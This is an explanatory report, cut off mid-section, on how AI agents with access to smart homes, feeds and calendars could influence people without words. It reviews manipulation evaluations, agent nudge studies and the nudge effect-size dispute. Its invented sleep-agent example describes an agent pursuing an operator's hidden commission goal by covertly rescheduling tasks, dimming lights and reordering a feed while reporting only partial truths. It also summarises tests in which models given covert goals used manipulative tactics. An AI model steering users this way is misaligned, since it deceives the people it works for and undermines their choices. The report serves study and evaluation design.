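# Influence without words by AI agents that control a person's home, feed or schedule

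## What influence without words is and which agents can exert it

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through tools or devices. In 2026 people can use agents to set the temperature of a bedroom, dim kitchen lights, build a social media feed or move a meeting. These settings affect what people do. Someone whose last meeting ends at seven will probably eat later than someone whose last meeting ends at five, regardless of what anyone tells them. Influence without words occurs when an agent changes a person's behaviour by changing their surroundings, without arguing for the new behaviour or asking for it.

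Influence is wordless when the agent's messages contain no argument for the behaviour it encourages. The agent may still confirm every change it makes and chat about the weather.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for influence without words comes from behavioural economics. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised it in their 2008 book *Nudge*, which is about human designers, such as those who lay out cafeterias and pension forms. The terms apply easily to AI agents, but the evidence on how well nudges work may not, because almost all of it is about nudges by people and simple software.

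*Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged, ordered, timed and preset when a person chooses. For example, a kitchen might have biscuits on the counter and fruit on the top shelf, or the reverse. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without removing options or materially changing their price. Moving the biscuits from the counter to the top shelf is a nudge if the household then eats fewer of them, since they are still available and cost no more than before.

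A *default* is what happens if the person does nothing. A thermostat programmed to lower the heating to 17 °C at ten in the evening will do so every night until someone changes the setting. *Friction* is the time or effort an option takes, which a designer can raise or lower. A television is harder to watch when the remote control is in a drawer upstairs. *Timing* is the moment at which a choice or prompt reaches the person. A reminder to take the bins out works better at seven in the morning, when the person is putting on shoes, than at noon, when they are at work.

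Influence without words differs from persuasion by argument, which works through reasons. If an agent writes that late meals disturb sleep, the person can ask for evidence, disagree and keep eating at nine. If the agent dims the kitchen lights instead, it makes no claim for the person to dispute. To resist the effect deliberately, the person has to notice the light and suspect that it has something to do with dinner.

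Coercion takes a choice away or attaches a threat to it. An agent that locked the fridge at eight would be coercing the household. The line between coercion and nudging is less clear than the definitions suggest, though, because an agent can make an option so difficult that it is practically unavailable. A person with no food in the house and no open shop nearby can't cook, even if nobody has forbidden it.

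Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's capacity to reason about a choice, though philosophers disagree about the exact test. It cuts across the other categories, since a spoken appeal can manipulate by causing panic and a nudge need not manipulate. For example, someone who tells an agent to dim the lights at ten so that they get to bed on time has knowingly set up a nudge against their own habits. The same dimming could be manipulative if the agent has an *undeclared aim*, meaning a behaviour it is trying to bring about that the person did not ask for and does not know about.

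### What an agent can set

A *lever* is anything in a person's surroundings that the agent can set. An *override* is the person's reversal of something the agent has set, such as turning the lights back up. Levers differ a good deal in how visible they are and how much work an override takes.

| Type of control | What the agent changes | What the person can notice | How the person can reverse it |
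|---|---|---|---|
| Home devices | Target temperature, or the heating schedule | Feeling warmer or cooler, often some minutes later; the number on the thermostat | Turn the dial. A schedule returns the next day unless the person edits it too |
| Home devices | Brightness and colour of lights | A sudden change, if they are in the room; much less if the light fades slowly or changes before they come in | Use the wall switch or the app |
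| Home devices | What a speaker or television plays next | The next track or programme, with no sign of what it displaced | Skip it or pick something else |
| Home devices | A standing automation (a rule that runs later, without the agent) | Nothing when the agent writes the rule; afterwards, its effects | Find the rule in the app and disable it |
| Feeds and apps | The order of posts or products | What is at the top, but not what has moved down | Rebuild or leave the feed, where the app allows it |
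| Feeds and apps | Preset options | A box with a tick in it, if they open that screen | Change the setting |
| Feeds and apps | Which buttons appear on the first screen | A missing button, if they go looking for it | Open the original app or menu |
| Calendars | The time of a meeting | A new entry and perhaps a notification | Move it, which means asking the other people |
| Calendars | The date of a task or reminder | Nothing on the original day, because no reminder arrives | Move it back, if they remember it |

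A person can reset a light in a second, but moving a meeting back takes a favour from a colleague, so people will put up with a meeting time they dislike for longer than a light they dislike. Changes that remove something, such as a reminder that would have come on Tuesday, are the hardest to notice because the person has nothing to see.

### Agents that already have this access

Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI models to other software. The software that controls the devices or the calendar runs a server, which publishes a list of tools and the values each tool accepts. The agent's model picks a tool, fills in the values (for example, a particular lamp and 30% brightness) and sends the request. The server carries it out and returns the result. The person may see a line about it in a chat window, or may only see the lamp dim.

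Google opened early access to its version, Home MCP, on 16 September 2026. Google's Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and any other agent that can call MCP tools can connect to it (Li, 2026, *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, a connected agent has access to every device in the home, from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, and to its event history. Google blocks agents from unlocking doors, and warns in its developer documentation that connecting an agent can bring "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

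Two of the uses that Google suggested matter more here than the headline camera uses. An agent can read a device's history, such as how long the lights stayed on, and could easily work out from it when a household cooks and sleeps. An agent can also generate a custom dashboard to replace the Google Home app's own screen, so it could be arranging the buttons that a person would use to override it.

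Few households are likely to have this yet. Constantin notes that early access is limited to US subscribers to a $20-a-month tier, who must first create a project on Google's cloud platform and configure the login credentials themselves. The number of devices within reach is still large. When Google offered similar controls to developers of ordinary apps in 2024, its *Home APIs enabling all developers to build for the home* put the total at over 600 million and gave the example of turning on the lights before a food delivery driver arrives.

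Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on a computer at home, goes further. Its official guide, *Model Context Protocol*, explains how to connect Claude or ChatGPT. The owner chooses which sets of tools the agent gets, and the default is all of them. One set offers only the controls that the system's voice assistant already has, for devices that the owner has chosen to expose. Another lets the agent read every log and history and "perform any action". An owner with an administrator account who accepts the defaults therefore gives the agent control of the whole house. According to the guide, Claude asks for permission before it uses the tools. Connecting is also getting easier. The notes for the October 2026 release, *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026), list a feature named "Connect your AI in one click".

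In *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*, the technology writer Bhutani (2026) found that Claude could switch devices on and off, adjust the climate settings, change the media players' queues, run timers and broadcast notifications around the house. In reply to a simple question, it reported that the main bedroom's ceiling lights were at about 52% and the air conditioning at 24.2 °C. In a poll included in the article, 30% of the 396 votes were for giving an AI full access to a smart home and 35% were for read-only access with guardrails. People who vote in polls on a gadget site are hardly typical, so this is weak evidence about the wider public.

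Switching a lamp is a single act, whereas an automation keeps acting after the conversation ends. A volunteer's add-on for Home Assistant, announced in the forum post *Brand New Claude.ai & ChatGPT integration (ha-mcp)*, lets an assistant edit automations on request. In one of its examples, a user asks to pause the evening music for three days, and the assistant disables the music rule and writes a second rule to turn it back on.

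Homey, a commercial smart-home hub, offers something similar. Homey first announced that ChatGPT and Claude could check and control devices, start existing automations (which Homey calls Flows) and set lighting moods. Its developer then added tools for creating and editing Flows, according to posts in the user forum's *Homey MCP Server* thread. *Homey's latest update lets ChatGPT build your smart home for you* (Wilmot, 2026) covers a June 2026 update that lets ChatGPT help build new automations from a description. Users in another forum thread, *Email: Homey in ChatGPT*, complained that the builder fell well short of Homey's advertising. One difficulty is that the more complex Flows are laid out on a visual canvas, and Claude, at least, has trouble working out where the pieces go.

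The *Homey MCP Server* thread also includes a partial example of an agent combining several means of influence. One user had connected Claude to a log of past device readings, which Homey's own tools did not supply, and asked for a report at 10:16 on a December evening in 2025. Claude's reply put the user's usual weeknight bedtime at about 11:15. It offered to start cooling the bedroom 45 minutes later and to dim the kitchen lights to 40%. This is one person's anecdote, and every suggestion was for comfort, security or a lower electricity bill. But a less friendly agent would need the same behavioural history, predicted bedtime and control of the kitchen lights.

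Access to calendars is at least as well developed. According to Anthropic's help pages, Claude can create, update and delete events in Google Calendar and look for times when all attendees are free. Anthropic's *Google Calendar* also lists tools for suggesting times and responding to invitations. A connector for BusyCal, a Mac calendar program, joined Anthropic's (2026) directory in August, with tools that can move events and defer tasks. In May 2026, Google opened a public preview for developers of a server that connects AI agents to its Workspace office software (Google, *New: Agent tools and security updates for Google Workspace developers*, 2026).

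Feeds are the weakest case of the three. Attie, an assistant from the social network Bluesky, comes closest by building custom feeds from plain-language requests. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* gives the example of a request for electronic music and experimental sound from people in the user's own network. Attie was invitation-only at its launch in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). It makes the feeds that people ask for, which is a long way from an outside agent rearranging what someone sees on any network they use. But a request for "calm posts from friends" still leaves the assistant to decide which calm posts come first.

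### An invented example: the sleep agent and the meal deliveries

The company, customer and evening in this example are invented. Only the kinds of access are real, and no single product described above provides all of them.

A company sells an agent that helps people sleep better. The company is the agent's *operator*, meaning it runs the agent and writes its standing instructions. It also earns a commission from a meal-delivery service, so its instructions include a second aim, which customers never see, of getting them to order more evening meals for delivery.

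Joan signs up for an AI agent because she wants to be asleep by eleven. She connects it to her lights, calendar, task list and a custom social feed, and lets it make small changes without asking each time. She cooks on most weeknights.

On her task list, "order groceries" is set for 8 p.m. on Tuesday, for delivery the next afternoon. The agent moves the task to Thursday and tells her it did so to keep Tuesday evening free of screens. At 2 p.m. on Wednesday, a colleague asks for an hour of her time that week. Both are free at 5:45 p.m. that day and at 11 a.m. on Thursday. The agent books 5:45 and reports, truthfully, that this was the first time that suited them both.

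Joan's meeting ends at 6:45, and she walks into a kitchen where the lights are a warm orange at 30%. A notification on her phone reads "Evening lighting on". The fridge contains eggs and half a jar of pesto. She sits down in the living room, which is brighter, and opens her feed, which she had asked to show calm posts from people she knows. The first post is a friend's photograph of a bowl of noodles, which would otherwise have appeared eleven places further down. At 7:05 she orders noodles. At 10:15 the agent lowers the bedroom lights and wishes her good night, and by 10:50 she is asleep.

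The agent wrote nothing false and never mentioned delivery. Each change could also be justified as helping Joan sleep or as an ordinary convenience. Deferring the groceries made cooking harder, and the late meeting meant that Joan decided about dinner when she was tired and hungry. The lighting made one room less pleasant to work in, and the feed showed her food at the right time. The story assumes that these changes have an effect. Experiments would be needed to measure how much each one would influence a real person, and the effects would probably differ.

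The agent can pursue its undeclared aim by choosing among settings that serve the declared one equally well. Joan's sleep would have been no worse with the meeting on Thursday morning, or with the noodles in twelfth place, so the agent could pick the settings that favoured delivery without doing worse on the goal she can check. She is sleeping better, so she has no complaint. Asking her to approve each change would not help much, because a meeting at 5:45 and a dimmer kitchen are both reasonable things to approve.

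The groceries fit the definition of a nudge least well. Joan could still have made an omelette or gone to a shop, so cooking remained possible and its price had not changed. But if the fridge had been empty and the shops shut, the agent would in effect have removed that option for the night, even though its message about a screen-free Tuesday would have been the same.

An honest sleep agent might have made all four changes on a particular Wednesday. But it would have had no reason to make them mainly on evenings when Joan was likely to cook, and to leave the kitchen bright on evenings when she had already ordered.

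## What current persuasion tests measure and leave out

AI companies and university researchers test whether AI models can change what people believe and, less often, what they do. Almost all of these tests take place in a chat window, so they would be hard to use on the sleep agent in the invented example, which got Joan to order noodles without ever mentioning dinner. One of the most detailed tests comes from Google DeepMind. Parts of it would work on an agent like Joan's, but other parts would not detect the agent's influence.

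### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for instance, Americans divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. About a third of the participants then read information cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The cards favoured one option, as the model did, so the studies compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

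The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to pursue a covert goal, such as moving the person towards the risky fund. In one condition, they also ordered it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't specify tactics and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The second condition is closer to the situation of Joan's agent.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had two chances to act on it. One was free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and the other cost money. Americans in the policy studies could donate some or all of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, those in the finance studies could stake a $1 bonus on their chosen portfolio, and those in the health studies could give up bonus money for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

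| Subject | Existing view grew stronger | View reversed | Free action | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of chat beat the cards | Both kinds of chat beat the cards | Both kinds of chat beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards; the chat with orders to manipulate did best | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | Both beat the cards |
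| Health | The chat with only a covert goal did worse than the cards | The chat with orders to manipulate did best | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model therefore changed what people did with their money only in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people understand the funds, which would make part of the finance effect fairly innocent. In health, the cards worked unusually well, and participants found the model repetitive. Results from India also differed from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only on Americans learns little about its Indian users.

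*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives more reason for caution about money. The experiment had 572 participants. Those who made decisions entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. The charity was real, unlike Google DeepMind's campaign groups, and everyone knew whether they were talking to an AI.

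### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also measured the model's *propensity*, meaning how often it attempted manipulation. They kept this separate from its *efficacy*, which is how much people's beliefs or actions changed compared with the control group. To measure propensity, they had another AI model read every reply in the public policy conversations and look for eight verbal cues:

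- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers checked the automated reader against 5,401 annotations by crowdworkers, as well as some by experts and by their own team.

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The second figure matters more for agents that people might use, because the model used these tactics even though it had been told to avoid deception.

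More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy studies, the two kinds of chat were about equally effective on every outcome, although one contained manipulative cues more than three times as often. People changed their views less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so the model may, for example, have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

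The two policy set-ups thus looked very different by cue count but the same by outcome. Both measurements are useful, though a low cue count is poor evidence that a model has little influence.

### Where the test stops

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from nudging, which "alters the choice architecture for the target". Their test therefore leaves out Joan's late meeting and dim kitchen. But the two overlap, because their definition of manipulation includes exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, and many nudges do this.

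The list of cues would not help much either. Joan's agent sent her messages such as "Evening lighting on", which contain no guilt, fear or false promises. The agent would score 0% on propensity even if it had caused all her takeaway orders that month. Giving the automated reader a log of the agent's actions wouldn't solve the problem, because setting a lamp to 30% brightness matches none of the eight cues.

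The studies also cover only text. Akbulut and colleagues mention audio and video for future work, but these are also ways for a model to talk to someone. In Google DeepMind's accompanying post, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says the company will also look at how "agentic capabilities" contribute to manipulation, but does not say what such a test would involve.

Comparing people's behavior with a control group's works whether the influence comes from a message or a thermostat setting, so this part of the method could be used to test influence without words. Google DeepMind has released its materials for others to use, but testers would need a different kind of trial that varies the agent's settings instead of its messages.

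### What the companies' safety documents cover

Large AI companies publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they look for, and reports on how each new model did. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists harmful manipulation among these abilities. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory.

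That wording does not rule out influence through actions, but the evidence Google DeepMind has used to apply it comes from conversations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) drew on the early results of the studies described above. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the control condition without generative AI but not clearly more effective than earlier models, and it stayed below the level that would trigger a closer look. The threshold also concerns large-scale harm, so an agent that sold a few thousand households more takeaway food than they would otherwise have chosen would probably never come near it.

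Anthropic has a test in which the model takes actions. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the version introduced with Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social network whose tools the model can operate. The model has to run an entire influence campaign, such as one to discourage people from voting, against moderators and opponents. Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do.

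In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put a similar version of that model within the range associated with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. It added that the test measures performance in a simulation and appears saturated, meaning that it is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. Of the tests in the companies' documents, this one comes closest to measuring influence through actions. But the actions are mostly ways of delivering messages to many people, and the model doesn't control anyone's home or calendar.

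It is less clear whether OpenAI measures its models' influence on users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens with the model's hacking ability, which reached the company's "Critical" level. The changes OpenAI made to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in the week after launch concern alignment tests, including one that sets a trap for the model to see whether it misbehaves. Neither detail settles the question, so anyone approving an agent built on OpenAI's models should ask the company. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), by contrast, lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it assesses, alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

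Researchers outside the companies run tests too. According to Akbulut and colleagues, earlier experiments with human participants measured changes in belief but did not count how often a model used manipulative tactics. Other tests measure only propensity, meaning whether a model will try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost always declined on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. These results show a good deal about what the models are willing to write, but the test did not examine what they would do if they controlled a device such as a light switch.

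Kran and colleagues published DarkBench in 2025 and named it after *dark patterns*, which are designs that trick or pressure people, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and ten to cancel. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, DarkBench checks for flattery, sneaking and attempts to keep people using the product. It tests only single replies to single prompts and involves no human participants, so it can't measure whether these tactics change people's behaviour.

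*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes ordinary dark patterns, which work through visual or structural design, from those of language models, which work through language. An agent that builds a dashboard or reorders a feed doesn't fit this distinction, because it is a language model that influences people through the design of what they see and use.

### Experiments that nudge the agent

There is much more research on the reverse case, where a website or an experimenter arranges the options to nudge an AI agent's choice. These studies test how agents respond to influence and include people only for comparison.

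In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) gave leading models a decision task that psychologists had designed for humans. They tried defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges calculated from a model of how people choose. Weak cues that had a slight effect on people had a considerably larger effect on the agents. The nudges led agents to better choices as well as worse ones. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. Some newer reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computation.

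*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used a more realistic setting. It introduced ABxLab, a program that sits between an agent and a website and edits each page before the agent reads it. The agent had two products from the same category open in separate tabs. In the main experiment, their ratings were within ten points of each other and their prices within 50%. ABxLab added a line below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!", and the agent put one of the products in its basket.

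The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, and had 30 people make 50 choices each for comparison. A nudge made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and seeing the product first changed that likelihood by 4 points. Among agents, the largest shifts from nudges, order, ratings and prices exceeded 90 points. Agents were often three to ten times as sensitive as people.

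The comparison group had only thirty people, and the models date from 2025. Some of the ten added lines also go beyond nudging as defined here, because "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes the price and an expert's recommendation is a reason to buy, though not always a good one. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that software would be less easily swayed than its owner when shopping.

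The cleanest test of a default is in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026). GUI (graphical user interface) agents operate websites through a browser, much as a person would. The researchers adapted a human experiment with an online grocery shop and ran it on 3,600 agents built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had to buy ingredients for a dinner with friends, choosing between two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes, milk and pasta.

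For some agents, the shop preselected one of the two products. For others, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction, and for the rest it did neither. The researchers nudged half the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so if the nudges had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time.

| Condition | Nudged product chosen, no reasoning | Nudged product chosen, high reasoning |
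|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents somewhat less likely to accept the preselected product, an effect seen mainly in each company's larger model. It also made them slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label, mainly in the smaller models. Paying for a model that thinks longer therefore probably won't solve the problem.

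These percentages may not indicate any harm to users. The instructions expressed no taste in tomatoes, so an agent that took the preselected ones may have served its user just as well. The experiment shows how agents choose when the user has stated no preference, not whether they would ignore what the user wants. *CAVEAT* (2026) is a benchmark for the harder case, in which steering conflicts with the user's interests. Its simulated marketplaces use ranking, pricing and page design to favour randomly chosen products, but never the best one for the user, so an agent that follows the steering always makes a worse choice for its user.

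### How influence on the agent reaches the user

When an agent buys something on a person's behalf, the person lives with the result, so a seller who can steer the agent may be able to steer its user without the user seeing the seller's page. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists two problems separately: agents that steer the people they deal with, and outside businesses that shape agents through default settings or commercial incentives. In a home, a business that shapes an agent this way could easily cause it to steer the people who live there.

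Suppose Joan's agent is honest and its operator earns no commission. When the agent places her weekly order on a supermarket's site, it finds a box of ready meals already selected. It accepts the box and leaves out the vegetables, and on Wednesday Joan eats a lasagne from the box. The supermarket has changed her dinner, although neither she nor the operator wanted that, and a review of the agent's instructions would find nothing wrong. The experiments above give good reason to expect an agent to accept the box unless it has a strong instruction not to. They did not measure whether people like Joan then eat differently.

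A preselected box is harder to defend against than an ordinary attack. Security teams already test for *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. A preselected box contains no hidden instructions, so a filter that looks for malicious commands would have nothing to detect. Halimeh and colleagues point out that such boxes are a routine feature of the websites agents use.

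Rules written to protect human shoppers may not help either. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) discusses research in which shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. A platform could therefore sell more to agents by endorsing a product than by openly advertising it.

### The combination that lacks tests

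Influence can work through words or surroundings, and its target can be a person or an AI agent, which gives four combinations. The influencer is an AI system in the left-hand column below, and usually a seller, a website or an attacker in the right-hand column.

| | A person is the target | An AI agent is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Many tests, including those of Akbulut and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues, and DarkBench | Tests of prompt injection and of sales wording, as in ABxLab |
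| Surroundings | Hardly any tests | Several tests, including those of Halimeh and colleagues and *CAVEAT* |

Joan's sleep agent used the combination at the bottom left. No known published experiment has measured, against a control group, how an agent influenced real people by controlling their lights, feeds or calendars. A company may have run one privately.

The nearest exception concerns shopping sites. *Deception at Scale* (2025) examined about a thousand online shop components, of 15 kinds, that language models had written on request. Deceptive designs were common, and became considerably more common when the request mentioned a business interest, such as larger orders. Requests that stressed the user's interests did not reduce them by as much. So models will build manipulative surroundings for people, sometimes without being asked to manipulate anyone. However, the study did not measure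 the designs' effect on shoppers, and the models did not adjust a design in response to a particular person, as a home agent could.

Tests of smart-home agents use the right devices but measure something other than influence. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), an agent receives a request, controls devices or writes automations, and has to ask for clarification when the request is ambiguous. *SmartBench* (2026) tests whether an agent notices when devices are in an abnormal state. An agent with an undeclared aim could understand requests perfectly, as Joan's did, and do very well on both.

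People also have fewer defences against changes to their surroundings than against words. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models on a task in which they tended to recommend sponsored products. The ten open-source models recommended the sponsored product 47% of the time on average, but only 1% of the time when the user's message included a short addition, such as a request for a comparison. Joan could similarly ask for a list of every free slot before her agent books a meeting and see that Thursday at 11 was open, but she would first need some reason to suspect the meeting.

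None of this shows that wordless influence is stronger than talk, and one comparison suggests the opposite. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose electronic books. The researchers picked the sponsored titles at random. People chose these titles substantially more often when an AI actively promoted them in conversation than when they had a traditional placement in search results. Placement changes a person's surroundings, but it is only one way to do so, and no agent was adjusting it to suit the person.

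## How far changes in choice architecture move people

There are no trials of home agents, so the closest evidence comes from nudges that people designed. Researchers have tested these hundreds of times in places such as cafeterias, workplaces and online shops. None of the experiments described here involved an AI agent.

Estimates of the average effect range from moderate to zero, mainly because researchers disagree about how many unsuccessful studies went unpublished. The average may also be a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to approve an agent that can try many nudges and keep the ones that work.

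### Effect sizes and missing studies

To compare experiments that measure different things, such as calories and pension contributions, researchers convert each result into an *effect size*. This is usually d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). If bedtimes in a trial have a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a nudge that makes the average bedtime 20 minutes earlier has a d of 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

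The best-known estimate for nudges comes from a *meta-analysis*, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) found an average effect size of 0.43 (corrected from 0.45) across 447 effects from more than 200 studies. In the bedtime example, that is about 17 minutes. The effects varied a great deal, and the researchers expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

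The average could be much too high because of *publication bias*, the tendency for studies with welcome results to be published more often. Imagine that many teams test a useless nudge, each on 100 people in two equal groups. About one team in 40 will find a statistically significant benefit by luck, and the average benefit those teams find will be about 0.47. If journals publish only these results, readers will see only successful experiments, with a medium-sized effect on average.

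Small studies need a large effect to reach significance, so when there is publication bias, the small studies that get published report larger effects than the big ones do. Mertens and colleagues found this sign of bias in their own data. They calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe. But they thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case, and they kept the uncorrected average as their headline figure.

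### The dispute over the average

Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which fits many statistical models to the same data and averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data well. Some of the models estimate how much less likely an unsuccessful result is to be published. Others use the link between a study's precision and its effect to estimate the effect a perfectly precise study would show. The overall estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or from 17 minutes of earlier bedtime to less than two.

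In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They excluded a few techniques, such as defaults, from the title's claim.

The title of Maier and colleagues' letter is blunter than the results underneath it. Overall, the data were about equally likely whether or not the average effect was zero, so the verdict was undecided. When the researchers kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero. They also looked separately at the three kinds of nudge in the original meta-analysis:

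| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, most precise estimate per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels and feedback | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders and commitments | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults and changes in effort | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Changing the structure of a choice is the closest match to what a home agent does, but after the correction it was still unclear whether such changes have any effect. The estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The evidence against an effect was stronger for the other two kinds of change, but those include labels and reminders, which mostly work by telling people things.

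In *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack challenges both RoBMA and the correction that had given −0.01. He points out that 91% of the published effects are positive. They cluster just above zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, so a peak near zero requires about as many negative effects as positive ones. Few negative effects appear in the journals, so the models treat the missing ones as unpublished.

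Schimmack argues that another explanation fits the data equally well: most nudges may do almost nothing, while some do a lot and hardly any backfire. Few studies would then be missing, and the average effect would be well above zero. We can't tell from the published results alone which explanation is right.

Schimmack also used the critics' own models to calculate how widely the true effects vary. The standard deviation was 0.3 for RoBMA and 0.5 for the other correction, and the positive effects averaged 0.26 and 0.44. These averages add no separate evidence that nudges work, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation. A designer who can't tell in advance which nudges will succeed gains nothing on average from this variation, so it is useful only to someone who can test nudges first and drop the failures.

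Schimmack's preferred method, z-curve, analyses only the positive results. It estimates their average at 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60, and predicts that 72% of the significant ones would be significant again in an exact repetition. This is decent evidence that some nudges have real effects. But the analysis doesn't address how many negative results are missing, and Schimmack accepts that there may still be substantial selection among the positive ones.

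Schimmack complains that the critics obscured how much nudges differ. This seems a little harsh, because Maier and colleagues wrote that some nudges might be effective, and Szaszi and colleagues reported that, even assuming severe bias, the effects would range up to 1.00 above or below the average.

### The portion study and other odd ingredients

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, think that the original average and the corrected ones are all meaningless. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the food studies with the largest and smallest effects in the pool. The largest effect, with a d of 3.08, came from a university cafeteria. Customers who bought a baked pasta dish got the standard portion on five days and a 50% larger portion for the same price on five other days. Neither the customers nor the cafeteria workers knew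 that the size varied, and customers ate more pasta when the portion was larger.

In the bedtime example, a d of 3.08 would mean going to bed two hours earlier. Schimmack explains that d is so large because it is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, which was small here. All the customers who cleared their plates had eaten exactly the same amount, so individuals differed very little. As an invented example, suppose a bigger plate leads people to eat 120 grams more pasta. If the standard deviation is 40 grams, d is 3, but if it is 150 grams, d is only 0.8. The cafeteria researchers also recorded the calories in the whole meal, which varied more from person to person. On that measure d was about 0.80, still a large effect.

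Trials of home agents could easily produce the same illusion. If an agent switches off the bedroom lights at 10:30 every night, the recorded lights-out times will barely vary, so moving them ten minutes earlier could give a very large d even if people lay awake in the dark for ten minutes longer. Testers should report the change in minutes, calories or orders alongside d, and measure what the person does as well as what the agent sets.

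Barbara Rolls, an author of the portion study, told Simmons and colleagues that it had involved no nudge, because the pasta dish was simply bigger or smaller. The smallest food effect, −0.24, came from an online experiment in which 750 people chose dinner from an imaginary restaurant menu. Fewer people chose a vegetarian dish when those dishes had their own section. The meta-analysis counted this as a nudge that backfired, but the researchers had expected the drop.

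The largest effect for reminders in the meta-analysis came from a sleep trial that sent 46 teenagers twice-daily texts about going to bed on time, including when to dim the lights. The texts had no clear effect on how long the group as a whole slept. The meta-analysis included only the result for the 20 white participants, who slept longer (d = 1.18).

Simmons and colleagues conclude that anyone predicting a nudge's effect should find out exactly what the nudge, the behaviour and the setting are, then read the best studies of similar cases. This is sound advice, but no such studies exist for home agents.

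### Larger pools and complete records

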